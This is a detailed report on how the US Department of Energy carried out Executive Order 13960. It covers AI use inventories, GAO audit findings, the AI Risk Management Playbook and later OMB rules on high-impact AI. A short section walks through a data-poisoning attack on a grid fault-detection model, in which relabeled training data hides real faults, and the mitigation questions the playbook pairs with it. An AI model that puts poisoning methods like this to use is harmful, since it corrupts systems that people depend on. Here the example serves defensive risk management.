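# How the US Department of Energy carried out Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI

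## What the order required and who answered for it at the Department of Energy

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on 3 December 2020. It sets nine principles for US civilian agencies to follow when they use artificial intelligence (AI). Each agency must also list its uses of AI every year, check them against the order, and fix or retire any that fall short.

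The Department of Energy (DOE) is one of the agencies the order covers. It funds energy and physics research, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees 17 national laboratories. DOE already had an AI office, the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO), when the order was issued. AITO coordinated the department's response until DOE dissolved it around the end of 2023.

### The office

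Energy Secretary Rick Perry set up AITO in September 2019, more than a year before the order. *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*, a notice from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, called it the "lynchpin" for all of DOE's AI work and said it was under Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science.

The office's early purpose was to expand the use of AI. In January 2021, a month after the order, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page still gave the office's vision as making DOE the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI. The mission statement was about delivering AI faster, spreading it through the department and finding partners. Neither statement mentioned trust or risk. The U.S. government's budget for fiscal year 2021, which predates the order, had also made AITO responsible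 for department-wide "guidance and oversight on AI", which was closer to what the order would need.

The office's first director, Cheryl Ingstad, took her oath in February 2020. Pamela Isom, who had earlier run application engineering at the US Patent and Trademark Office, succeeded to the post in August 2021, after the order was issued. In The Business of Government's *Insights from Pamela Isom*, an April 2022 interview, she gave the office's mission with one change: the AI it was to accelerate was now "responsible and trustworthy AI". The published interview does not mention Executive Order 13960, so it does not show that the order prompted this change. Isom described the subject as being at the center of her personal attention.

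She described an office in three parts:

- The portfolio team reviewed what DOE was spending on AI and looked for gaps. It also ran workshops on trustworthy AI, worked on tool kits for reducing risk, and had recently started a task force on responsible and trustworthy AI.
- The strategy team handled partnerships and communications, drafted a department-wide AI strategy, and was to run the AI Advancement Council, a new senior oversight body.
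- A leadership and administration group dealt with staffing and performance.

It is unclear how many people did this work. Isom gave no headcount and said of the budget only that it "appears better in 2023". The Department of Energy's *AITO Program Plan* (2021) ran from the last quarter of fiscal 2021 to the last quarter of fiscal 2022, when most of the order's deadlines fell, and emphasized aligning AI investments across the department. Isom described the office's approach as "more focused on impact than inventory", although she also said that governance began with understanding the inventory.

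### The nine principles

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), lists the principles. In plain words:

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values: agencies obey the Constitution and other law, including the law on privacy and civil rights.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: agencies look for uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and whose risks they can assess and manage.
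3. Accurate, reliable and effective: agencies use a system for the kind of task it was trained for, and make sure that it works.
4. Safe, secure and resilient: agencies protect their systems against weaknesses, manipulation and attack.
5. Understandable: experts and users can follow well enough how a system operates and what it produces.
6. Responsible and traceable: people have clear roles, and agencies document how they built a system and what goes in and out of it.
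7. Regularly monitored: agencies keep testing their systems against the principles and keep a means of switching them off.
8. Transparent: agencies tell Congress and the public about their use of AI, as far as privacy and security allow.
9. Accountable: agencies put safeguards in place, audit them and train their staff.

These principles are broad, and several carry a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable". The order contains no test for whether a particular model is "sufficiently understandable", for example. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was supposed to supply the detail, and had 180 days, until 1 June 2021, to publish a roadmap for government-wide policy guidance.

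The roadmap came very late. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 civilian agencies, counted it as delivered only in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order on AI set out a schedule for OMB. A separate law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, had required OMB to issue guidance by September 2021 on how agencies should acquire and use AI, but OMB did not publish a draft until November 2023. OMB's general policies on information technology still applied, but for nearly all of AITO's time in charge, DOE had nine principles and no common federal guidance on how to apply them to AI. AITO wrote its own aid, the AI Risk Management Playbook.

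### What the order covers, and what it leaves out

The order applies to federal agencies except the Department of Defense, agencies and components that work wholly in intelligence, and independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It uses the definition of AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which is broad enough to cover most software that learns from data or approximates a cognitive task. The order covers both existing and new systems, including AI embedded in other software and AI that an agency buys or has contractors build.

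The narrowing happens in three exclusions. The order does not apply to:

- AI used, "in whole or in part", in defense or national security systems;
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation;
- AI research and development.

Each exemption comes with a qualification. National security systems remain subject to other guidelines, such as those of the Department of Defense. Use of commercial products must still comply with the law. The principles "should inform" research aimed at future government applications, though this wording is only advisory.

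The third exclusion matters most at DOE, though in daily work at most agencies the second probably does. DOE's laboratories exist to do research. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, a 2025 web page that reuses the old office's name for a new "Scientific Superintelligence" project, lists pooling data from all 17 laboratories as the first task. Federal News Network reported that DOE had more than 10,000 scientists and engineers of its own, and quoted Fred Streitz, AITO's chief AI scientist, as saying that every DOE office used AI at some level. DOE, which has some of the government's deepest AI expertise, could therefore properly leave a large part of its AI work outside the order.

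Examples reported by Federal News Network suggest which uses the order might cover, though this is a reading of its text, not a DOE ruling. The department's inspector general was considering AI to flag possible fraud, which is an operational use, and the order covers planned uses as well as current ones. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were working to harden AI algorithms against threats, which looks like research and so falls outside the order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, used AI to assess data in its non-proliferation work. This may well count as national security, and the order lets the agency decide that itself. Another DOE office used AI to monitor threats to the electric grid, which the order might or might not cover.

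The third exclusion covers AI research, not every use of AI at a laboratory. A laboratory that uses AI to schedule maintenance or screen invoices is not doing AI research, and the order has no separate exemption for laboratories.

The order does not define when research becomes operational use. According to GAO, guidance from the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council allowed agencies to list some research projects, namely those that had produced "an agency product", such as a research paper, or whose results the agency had deployed or planned to deploy. Read generously, this could cover almost every laboratory project, since almost all of them produce a research paper. GAO found that nine agencies, not including DOE, had wrongly listed 277 research uses. State Department officials explained that they had expected theirs to be put into use.

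### The chain of deadlines

Section 5 of the order gave the CIO Council 60 days to issue guidance on what an inventory should contain. Each agency then had 180 days from the completion of that guidance to prepare its AI use case inventory, a list of its applications of AI that left out classified and sensitive ones. After completing the inventory, the agency had 120 days to write and approve a plan for bringing each application into line with the order or retiring it (the consistency plan). It had 180 days from approval to carry out the plan.

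That makes 540 days. The first column of dates below assumes everybody finished exactly on time. The second starts from October 2021, when, according to GAO, the CIO Council issued its guidance. GAO also gives August 2022 as the due date of the consistency plan. The other two dates in that column are calculated from these.

| Step | Time allowed | With no slippage | After the late guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
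| CIO Council issues guidance | 60 days from the order | 1 February 2021 | October 2021 |
| Agency prepares its inventory | 180 days from the guidance | 31 July 2021 | about April 2022 |
| Agency approves its consistency plan | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 | August 2022 |
| Agency carries out the plan | 180 days from approval | 27 May 2022 | about February 2023 |

DOE did not cause the delay of roughly eight months at the first step. That delay held up every later step, so an agency could have finished nothing by the end of 2021 without being late.

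The duties are also weakest at the step that would change or switch off a system. Agencies "shall" prepare inventories and "shall" develop plans, but they need only "strive" to implement the plans, "subject to existing resource levels".

The order gave each agency 60 days after completing its inventory to share it with other agencies, and 120 days to make it public, with allowances for privacy and security. It did not require agencies to publish their consistency plans, so the public could expect to learn what AI an agency used, but not necessarily what the agency had concluded about it. Agencies had to repeat the inventory every year, including the review for inconsistencies.

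### The responsible AI official

The order gave agencies 30 days, until 2 January 2021, to name one or more responsible officials. These officials would coordinate work on the principles inside the agency, deal with interagency groups, and approve the consistency plan. GAO describes the job as overseeing AI plans and activities and managing the inventory data that went to OMB and the public.

The order sets no rank for the post. All 23 agencies in GAO's audit had filled it by September 2023, with 29 officials in total. Seven were chief technology officers and five were chief data officers. DOE's was a "Senior Program Manager". The order required this official's approval for any plan to change or retire AI across a department with 17 laboratories, but gave the official no power to overrule a laboratory director who objected. Titles are a poor guide to influence, though, and a program manager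 in the central AI office may have known more about the department's systems than a senior executive with many other duties.

GAO's list gives positions but not names. The most likely holder of DOE's responsible official post is Jonnie Bradley of AITO, who signed the department's reply to the audit on 15 November 2023 as "Senior Program Manager". This is an inference, supported by the fact that the reply dealt with corrections to the inventory, which was the responsible official's job, and directed GAO's questions to Bradley. But more than one person may have had that title, since Isom had said in 2022 that a "seasoned program manager" led each of two AITO teams. GAO's September 2023 data also do not show when DOE first filled the post or whether it met the January 2021 deadline.

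Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer, was the first official publicly named in the role, after AITO's time. FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups* called her DOE's "new" responsible AI official but did not say whom she replaced. By then the post was being phased out across the government because Biden's 2023 order had created the more senior Chief AI Officer position.

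### No right to sue

Under Section 10, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but this one meant that a person who believed DOE was running an AI system in breach of the nine principles could not sue under the order to stop it. They could sue only under another law that the system also violated, such as a privacy or civil rights statute. The order also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Pressure on a slow agency had to come from the White House, Congress or auditors. GAO, which began its review in April 2022, could recommend changes but not order them.

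## How the department listed its uses of AI

DOE reported 117 AI use cases in fiscal 2022, about 180 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 340 in 2025. Much of the variation seems to come from changes in whether research projects at national laboratories counted as uses of AI. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much AI the department was using.

### What agencies had to fill in

The CIO Council's guidance of October 2021 came with a spreadsheet template. For each use case, as GAO sets out, an agency had to complete five groups of fields:

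- the name of the use case, and the agency and office it belongs to;
- a contact for questions from other agencies and the public;
- a summary of what the AI does, in at most 200 words, with its inputs and outputs;
- the life-cycle stage, with four permitted answers: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year;
- whether to withhold the entry from the public inventory, and if so why.

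Questions about techniques, training data, code and the underlying information system were optional. Two of them, on whether the agency could keep testing the code and whether it could monitor or audit performance, bear directly on the order's principles. DOE seems to have skipped all the optional questions in its public list of July 2022, the *DOE Agency Inventory of AI Use Cases*.

From 2023 the form also required agencies to give each use case an ID, the dates when work began and when the system went into use, information about the developer, and a statement on whether the use was consistent with the order. In 2024 the CIO Council replaced the old stages with five new ones, running from "initiated" to "retired". Congress had already made the inventory a statutory requirement through the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022.

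In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB called it impracticable to report every instance of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually and let agencies report those instances together. DOE now posts two spreadsheets on its inventory page, *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*. One is the full list, and the other gives estimated license counts for broad categories of use.

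### How an entry reaches OMB

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the department's current procedure for listing its uses of AI. The Office of the Chief Information Officer sends every part of the department a request for information, known as a data call. It runs webinars at the start and holds office hours every two weeks while the call is open.

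Staff in each office then enter their uses in the Data Call Application, a DOE tool for IT-related data calls. They can add, change or remove an entry, or carry one over from the previous year. The application checks for errors and has a built-in chain of approvals. Once an office has approved its list, the Chief Information Officer's staff review it with the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, another headquarters office, and submit the inventory to OMB. A working group of AI leads from across the department shares lessons and reviews new guidance.

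DOE wrote in the same plan that it had reported inventories every year since 2021 and had "proven processes" for making them complete. The early lists do not support that claim, and DOE does not give the date it began using the application for AI. Software of this kind can reject a blank field or flag a repeated name, but it is much less help in deciding whether a project is research or noticing that a laboratory has left something out. The people who enter and approve the data make those judgments, and each office reports on itself.

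### 117 use cases, of which 45 or none were public

For fiscal 2022, GAO counted 117 use cases in the inventory DOE sent to OMB, the third-highest total among the agencies it reviewed. GAO counted none of them as public, although DOE had posted a list with 45 entries in July 2022.

GAO probably counted none of DOE's 117 use cases as public because DOE had not recorded whether they could be released. GAO treated a use case as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable, so a blank counted the same as a refusal. DOE later named releasability as one of two required fields missing from its inventory, and elsewhere in the audit GAO credited DOE with having made the inventory public. The count is therefore weak evidence that DOE wanted to keep these uses secret. The rule also affected the government-wide figures, since DOE's 117 use cases made up a third of the 353 that GAO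 classed as sensitive or undisclosed.

If all 45 public entries were among the 117 use cases DOE gave OMB, DOE left 72 off the public list. Some may have been sensitive, a few were perhaps duplicates, and DOE may have compiled the two lists at different times. GAO's audit does not reproduce the 117, so readers cannot compare the two lists entry by entry. The lists do seem to have differed in at least one field. Every row of the public list ends in "No", apparently the answer to whether DOE should withhold the entry, but GAO found that field incomplete in the list DOE gave OMB.

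The 45 public entries come from only three parts of the department. Idaho National Laboratory supplied 34, the Office of Electricity ten and Brookhaven National Laboratory one. The other 15 laboratories have no entries.

Most of the entries describe research. One Idaho project would use machine learning to study how radiation changes uranium dioxide, and another would develop methods for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. A few look closer to practical use. The Office of Electricity's Grid Resilience and Intelligence Platform combined data from utilities with physical models to estimate what a major storm would do to the grid. Idaho researchers had trained and run a program for reading radiation spectra on a computer aboard the International Space Station.

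The entries give little detail. Eight of the Office of Electricity's ten have different names but the same summary, about exploring AI on data from grid sensors. Of the 45 entries, 44 leave the life-cycle stage blank, and the other lists "Problem Scoping", which is not one of the four permitted answers. A reader therefore has to guess from the wording of each summary whether DOE was running a system or only proposing one.

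### The 2023 list

The next list had about 180 use cases and almost no overlap with the first, according to FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House*. Roughly 130 came from the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Idaho's entries fell from 34 to two, which resembled earlier ones but were not clearly the same projects. The Office of Electricity's ten entries were gone. At least two use cases appeared to be listed more than once.

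The new entries included a machine-learning framework to protect power grids against cyberattacks, a system for spotting hazards at coal ash and mine-waste storage sites, and a method for predicting where undocumented abandoned wells are. Only nine of the 180 entries had an implementation date. One was a groundwater model that had been in use since 2003 but was missing from the 2022 list.

A DOE spokesperson attributed the growth to better guidance from OMB, saying that DOE had previously lacked clarity on "what precisely constitutes a use case" and on what counted as research. The entries that disappeared might have been for projects that were inactive during the reporting period or whose researchers had moved to other work.

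The first explanation accounts for only half of what happened. OMB told FedScoop that its 2023 instructions excluded research, including any use "unlikely to be incorporated into agency operations". A clearer rule could well have led the department to remove Idaho's projects, but it does not as easily explain the addition of some 130 entries from another laboratory, most of them apparently still in development. Those entries may have belonged on the list, since the order covers planned uses and a tool for finding abandoned wells, for example, has an obvious practical purpose. But some of the Idaho projects that were removed also had a practical purpose, such as those on detecting intrusions in industrial control systems.

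Inactivity does not seem enough to explain the missing entries either. Research projects often lapse, but it would be odd for nearly all of 45 to lapse between one list and the next. A simpler possibility, which DOE has not confirmed, is that each list's contents depended on which laboratory answered the data call in bulk. The 2022 list gives the same contact person for all 34 Idaho entries, which suggests that the laboratory compiled them centrally. If the National Energy Technology Laboratory did something similar a year later, neither list came close to covering all of the department's uses of AI.

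### Down to 79, then up to 340

DOE had 79 public use cases in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), less than half the 2023 figure. The department classed three of them as affecting people's rights or safety. DOE officials told GAO, for an audit published in July 2025, that the number fell because the 2024 guidance clarified the definition of research and development.

DOE had thus attributed both a fourfold rise and a later fall of more than half to the same kind of cause. This is plausible, because the rule did change. For 2024, as OMB summarized it, a research use belonged on the list only if it already controlled or significantly influenced decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement for its transfer into agency operations. Few early-stage laboratory projects would have had such an agreement. Its existence was also a matter of fact, whereas the 2023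 test had required a guess about a project's future.

The 2025 total of 340 was 330% higher, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The rule had loosened again. Agencies were generally to leave out basic and applied research unless it aimed to create an application for their own use, a much easier condition to meet than having an approved agreement. OMB also told agencies to lean towards including a use when in doubt.

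FedScoop reported no explanation from DOE for the 2025 increase. NASA's increase was far larger, from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman said that actual use had not changed much but the agency was now including research it had previously left out. DOE's count had changed in the same direction as NASA's in 2024, and both agencies had given the same reason, so a similar change in reporting probably accounts for a good part of DOE's 2025 increase too. It is unclear how much of the rest was new AI. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who had analyzed the data, said the increase across government was probably both real and an effect of better reporting, and that NASA was also a factor.

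The 2025 lists also came out late. The White House had asked for public inventories by 2 December 2025, then moved the date to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown.

### What GAO asked DOE to fix

GAO found that DOE's fiscal 2022 inventory left out required information and repeated some use case names. It did not name DOE among the agencies that had listed software that turned out not to be AI. Nor did it name DOE among the nine agencies it faulted for listing research, which is more surprising given what the public list contained. GAO does not explain why. Perhaps the 117 entries were different in kind from the 45, or the guidance's allowance for some research covered them.

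These faults were common. Of the 20 agencies with inventories, 15 had gaps or inaccuracies in them, and the five with complete information listed only 19 use cases in total. Filling in every field is easier for the Department of Education, which had one use case, than for a department with 17 laboratories.

In Recommendation 13, GAO said the Secretary of Energy should ensure that the inventory included all the required information and followed the instructions. DOE agreed. In its November 2023 reply, AITO said the missing fields were life-cycle stage and releasability, promised to remove the duplicate names, and estimated that the work would be finished by 1 March 2024.

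DOE did not finish by then. In March 2024 it told GAO that it would update the inventory to follow OMB's revised instructions, and moved the date to 31 December 2024. Waiting made some sense, because OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) did not come out until August, and agencies' submissions were due on 16 December. DOE was in effect planning to answer GAO with its next regular inventory. But the original problem was two empty columns and some repeated names, which DOE could have corrected without new guidance.

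GAO's tracking page still lists the recommendation as open, and its last entry for DOE is the March 2024 update. DOE may have fixed the faults already, because GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed the fix. But publishing a newer inventory is not always enough. The Department of Homeland Security responded to the same recommendation with its 2023 inventory, and GAO found that gaps remained.

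### DOE beside other agencies

DOE's totals rose and fell in a pattern closer to NASA's than to almost any other agency's. The table combines GAO's figures for fiscal 2022, OMB's for 2024 and those that Government Executive (2026) reported for 2025. The 2022 column includes use cases that agencies sent to OMB but did not release, while the 2024 column counts only public ones.

| Agency | Fiscal 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
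|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
| Department of Energy | 117 | 79 | 340 |
| Health and Human Services | 87 | 271 | 447 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Justice | 4 | 240 | 314 |

The last three agencies reported more uses each time. NASA and DOE, which both do a lot of research, reported fewer and then many more. The Department of Commerce's total, the second highest in fiscal 2022, also fell, from 285 that year to 57 in 2024. Across 11 agencies that GAO compared, reported use cases nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, while DOE's fell by more than half.

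DOE had a public list in the first year. According to FedScoop, researchers at Stanford University's RegLab reported in December 2022 that many agencies were behind on their first inventories. The number of agencies submitting use cases has since grown from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

Following one system from one list to the next is still difficult. The ID that agencies have had to supply since 2023 should make this possible even when a project changes its name, but FedScoop reported that not every agency maintains its IDs.

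### One entry: the emergency-alert tool

FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* describes a tool in the 2025 inventory from Dataminr, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events. The tool uses natural language processing, or software that analyzes ordinary written language, to report on incidents near National Nuclear Security Administration sites and other DOE locations. DOE deployed it in January 2025 and expected it to speed up emergency reporting and perhaps save money.

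The inventory is best suited to this kind of use. DOE bought a commercial product and used it, so the research exclusion does not apply. DOE listed the tool even though its link to nuclear weapons sites might have been grounds to leave it out as part of a national security system. Unlike almost every other entry on the 2022 list, this one makes clear that the system is in operation.

DOE wrote in the entry that it was using the AI instead of "a large team" it would otherwise have needed for "coding and development" work on emergency services. FedScoop's headline presents this as handing emergency work over to a machine, and Dia Adams, board chair of the think tank The AI Table, warned that replacing human expertise in emergencies could weaken oversight. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, thought DOE was buying a system instead of employing people to build and staff one,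 which fits the words "coding and development" better. But he too saw risks in relying on an automated system before anyone had established that it works.

DOE did not describe in the inventory how it reduces the tool's risks, and did not answer FedScoop's request for comment before publication. It may still have safeguards. A missed alert near a nuclear site could delay an emergency response, and a false one could send responders to the wrong place. FedScoop's account of the entry does not show how often the tool makes either mistake or whether a person checks its alerts before anyone acts on them.

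## How uses of AI were checked against the order's principles

Until 2024, DOE was supposed to compare every use on its inventory with the order's nine principles. Since then, OMB's rules have focused on the smaller number of uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, which DOE's Chief AI Officer can now stop. The later check is stricter, but it relies heavily on staff to report their own systems.

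### DOE's own principles, or the order's

DOE appears to have applied the order's nine principles rather than adopting its own. AITO's Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force was to propose a set for the department in 2022, but DOE does not seem to have published one. MeriTalk reported that Isom spoke in March 2022 of "our responsible and trustworthy principles", which she said included staying close to models after deployment. She may have meant the order's principles, since one of them already calls for regular monitoring.

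A later document also suggests that the Department of Energy had not issued general AI principles of its own. In 2025, OMB told agencies to explain in their compliance plans how they would update any such principles. The department's plan listed a guide to generative AI and several policies it meant to write or revise, but no general set of principles. The task force may still have produced a draft that the department kept internal.

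### The AI Risk Management Playbook

AITO wrote the AI Risk Management Playbook to help project teams apply the order's principles. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness*, a set of AITO slides from October 2021, describes a version open only to DOE users. They could search it by keyword or filter the risks by life-cycle stage, asset at risk, or principle.

The public version covers 138 risks and recommends ways to reduce each one. Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE's AI Risk Management Playbook*, a short commentary for developers and lawyers, counted the risks under each principle:

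| Principle | Risks |
|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 |
| Accountable | 14 |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 |
| Regularly monitored | 8 |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 |
| Understandable | 6 |
| Transparent | 5 |

The counts add up to exactly 138, so AITO seems to have filed each risk under one main principle. Just over half the risks concern accuracy or security. According to the commentary, this is a sign of how DOE thinks about AI risk, though the principles with fewer entries may matter just as much. Another explanation is that technical faults are easier to split into separate entries than a failure to inform the public.

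In March 2022, Isom said the public version would appear in fiscal 2023, but AITO released it that August, before the fiscal year began. *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (Cooper, 2022) described it as a reference guide that users could adapt to their own projects. Isom was planning town halls to collect comments and another release with more functions.

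Use of the playbook seems to have been voluntary. The order does not mention it, and neither AITO's slides nor the press accounts describe any approval that depended on it.

### One risk, from entry to mitigation

One of the attacks in AITO's slides is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model learns something false. Suppose a DOE team is training a model to detect faults on the electric grid, using some sensor data it bought. If an attacker has relabeled real faults in that data as normal readings, the model may miss the same kinds of faults on the live grid.

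This risk fits best under the principle that AI should be safe, secure and resilient. A team could filter the playbook by that principle and by the data acquisition stage. For that stage, the slides recommend a chain of custody, a record of where the data came from and who handled it. The team would ask whether the data set was purchased, who compiled and labeled it, and whether anyone had cleaned and encrypted it.

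The slides have more questions for the later stages:

- During development, the team asks who trained the model, whether someone could subvert the training, and where the test data came from. If the same seller supplied the test data, the model could pass its tests and still be poisoned.
- At deployment, it asks whether anyone is monitoring the system for anomalies.
- Once the model is making predictions, it asks whether they are accurate, reliable and unbiased, and who has access to them.

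These questions come from the slides, and the wording of the playbook entry may differ. Answering them does not settle what a team should do. For example, a team that could not find out who had labeled its data would still have to decide whether to discard the data, test it further or accept the risk.

In *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI*, Acharya (2021) quoted Isom describing a project that reaches 80% accuracy when the team wanted 90%. Isom said the playbook helps a team see what it can do about such a shortfall and what to consider in the design. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so the 90% would be the team's own target.

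### The playbook and NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing its AI Risk Management Framework over the same period. The framework is a general guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, whereas AITO's playbook catalogues particular risks and is arranged around an order that binds only federal agencies.

The playbook came before NIST's finished framework. NIST issued the second draft of the framework within days of DOE's announcement of the public playbook, and the final version in January 2023. In October 2021, according to MeriTalk, Isom planned to develop the playbook further with NIST and align it with the framework. By March 2022 she was also saying that NIST was "integrating aspects of the playbook" into its own work, though it is unclear how much NIST took from it. At the public release she said the playbook was meant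 to complement existing frameworks, not replace them.

NIST's guidance seems to have lasted longer at DOE than AITO's playbook. In its October 2025 compliance plan, DOE said it would keep incorporating NIST's framework material and did not mention the playbook. Nearly five years after the order, it also still planned to develop "a standardized procedure in analyzing AI tools".

### The consistency plan

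A team could use the playbook to improve a system, but DOE was supposed to use the consistency plan to decide whether to keep the system. GAO also expected each agency to explain in its plan how it would keep its inventory up to date.

GAO found that DOE was one of ten agencies with such a plan as of September 2023. Eight had none, including the Departments of Commerce and the Interior, which had concluded that their uses already complied. NASA got partial credit because its plan had no steps for dealing with AI that did not comply. GAO gave DOE full credit, so DOE's plan presumably included such steps.

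GAO gives no further detail about DOE's plan, which the department did not have to publish. GAO does not name any application that DOE changed or retired under the plan. It also does not say when the plan was approved, so it is unclear whether DOE met the August 2022 deadline.

The inventory that DOE sent to OMB was missing life-cycle stages, and a reviewer would struggle to decide whether to retire a system without knowing whether it was running. DOE may still have checked its systems and found nothing inconsistent with the principles, since they are broad enough that a reviewer could pass most systems.

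### GAO's scorecard

In the same audit, GAO assessed whether 23 civilian agencies had carried out their AI duties. DOE was one of ten that had met every duty that applied to them. Two of the other nine, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, had reported no AI. Among the 20 agencies that did report AI, DOE was one of eight that had met all their duties.

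DOE did prepare an inventory, make it public, name a responsible AI official and write the consistency plan, as GAO's table shows. The table also shows DOE as having a plan on its powers to regulate AI outside government, which looks like a mistake. A note to the table lists DOE among the agencies that reported having no such powers, and the text names only two agencies with such a plan, Health and Human Services and Justice. The table contains the same contradiction for the US Agency for International Development. "Not applicable" would fit both agencies better and would not change DOE's overall result.

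In a note beneath the table, GAO warned that the table showed only whether agencies had developed inventories, not whether those inventories were complete and accurate. This is why DOE could get full marks for its inventory even though GAO told the department to fix it in the same audit. The marks are good evidence that DOE had produced the required documents, but not that anyone had tested an AI system against any of the order's principles.

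### The 2024 test: rights and safety

OMB took a different approach in March 2024 with a memo called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo, numbered M-24-10, required agencies to follow minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. A system involved in decisions about housing, jobs or credit could count as rights-impacting, according to *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, an analysis by the privacy organization EPIC. Agencies had to end uses that did not comply, and they had until December 2024 to bring the related contracts into compliance or terminate them.

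Of DOE's public use cases, only the three in these groups had to meet the new minimum practices. The nine principles still applied to any others that the order covered.

### The 2025 test: high-impact AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced the 2024 memo in April 2025. It uses a single label, high-impact AI, for systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets, including classified information.

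A tool's output is a principal basis for a decision if the decision rests mainly on it. A tool that contributes to an important decision in a lesser way can fall outside the definition. A tool can still meet the definition even if a person makes the final decision.

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact. Several are close to DOE's ordinary work, such as safety-critical functions of infrastructure, work with hazardous chemicals, control of access to government facilities, and testing equipment whose failure would be dangerous. The list also includes emergency services, so the classification of the Dataminr alert tool in DOE's 2025 inventory could depend on how much staff rely on its alerts when they respond to emergencies. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can reopen the question at any time.

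For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
2. complete an AI impact assessment, covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public;
3. monitor it for harm and for changes in performance;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
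7. let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Neither the playbook nor the order had requirements this definite. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The order had required them only to "strive" to carry out their plans.

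Limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Like the 2025 inventory rules, the memo excludes research unless it aims at an application for the agency's own use. The statutory definition of "agency" that OMB uses also complicates matters for DOE, because it leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defense research. But the memo covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so some work at those laboratories might still be covered.

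### How DOE finds high-impact uses

The Department of Energy set out its procedure in October 2025. A High-Impact AI Working Group, with members from across the department, wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. DOE planned to give every office the checklist for use in planning AI projects. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, which already reviews plans for IT purchases, would ask for the completed checklist whenever a purchase involved AI. Offices would also have to identify high-impact uses in the yearly inventory.

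The purchase review is the more independent of these checks because someone outside the project sees the plan before DOE spends the money. When staff build a system themselves or use an old tool for a new purpose, DOE relies on the owner to report it. The department described its decisions as "based on self-reporting" and said it was still developing ways to handle uses that arise between inventories.

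One advantage of self-reporting is that the owner usually knows best what a system does and who relies on its output. But the owner also has a reason to answer no, because answering yes brings seven sets of duties and possibly a delay. DOE's plan does not mention spot checks or any other way to find unreported uses.

If an owner cannot carry out the minimum practices, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to grant a waiver or whether DOE may have to end the use. OMB allows a waiver only after the officer finds in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. A lack of staff or money would not be enough on its own.

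The Chief AI Officer must make this decision personally, recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of every waiver, as far as the law allows, or state that they have none. The public had no comparable way to learn what an agency had decided under its consistency plan.

### Stricter checks on purchases

DOE tightened the purchase review in May 2026. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers, applies when AI is a predominant part of a purchase. The office that wants the system must complete an AI impact assessment before DOE invites bids or, in a simplified purchase, before DOE awards the contract. The assessment rates the system's impact as low, moderate or high and covers privacy, security, data quality, bias testing, explainability and human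 oversight.

A purchase of high-impact AI needs the Chief AI Officer's written agreement, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before DOE can award the contract. A privacy officer may also have to review purchases that involve personal information. DOE's assessment therefore comes earlier than OMB requires, since OMB asks for one only before deployment, when an agency may already have paid for the system.

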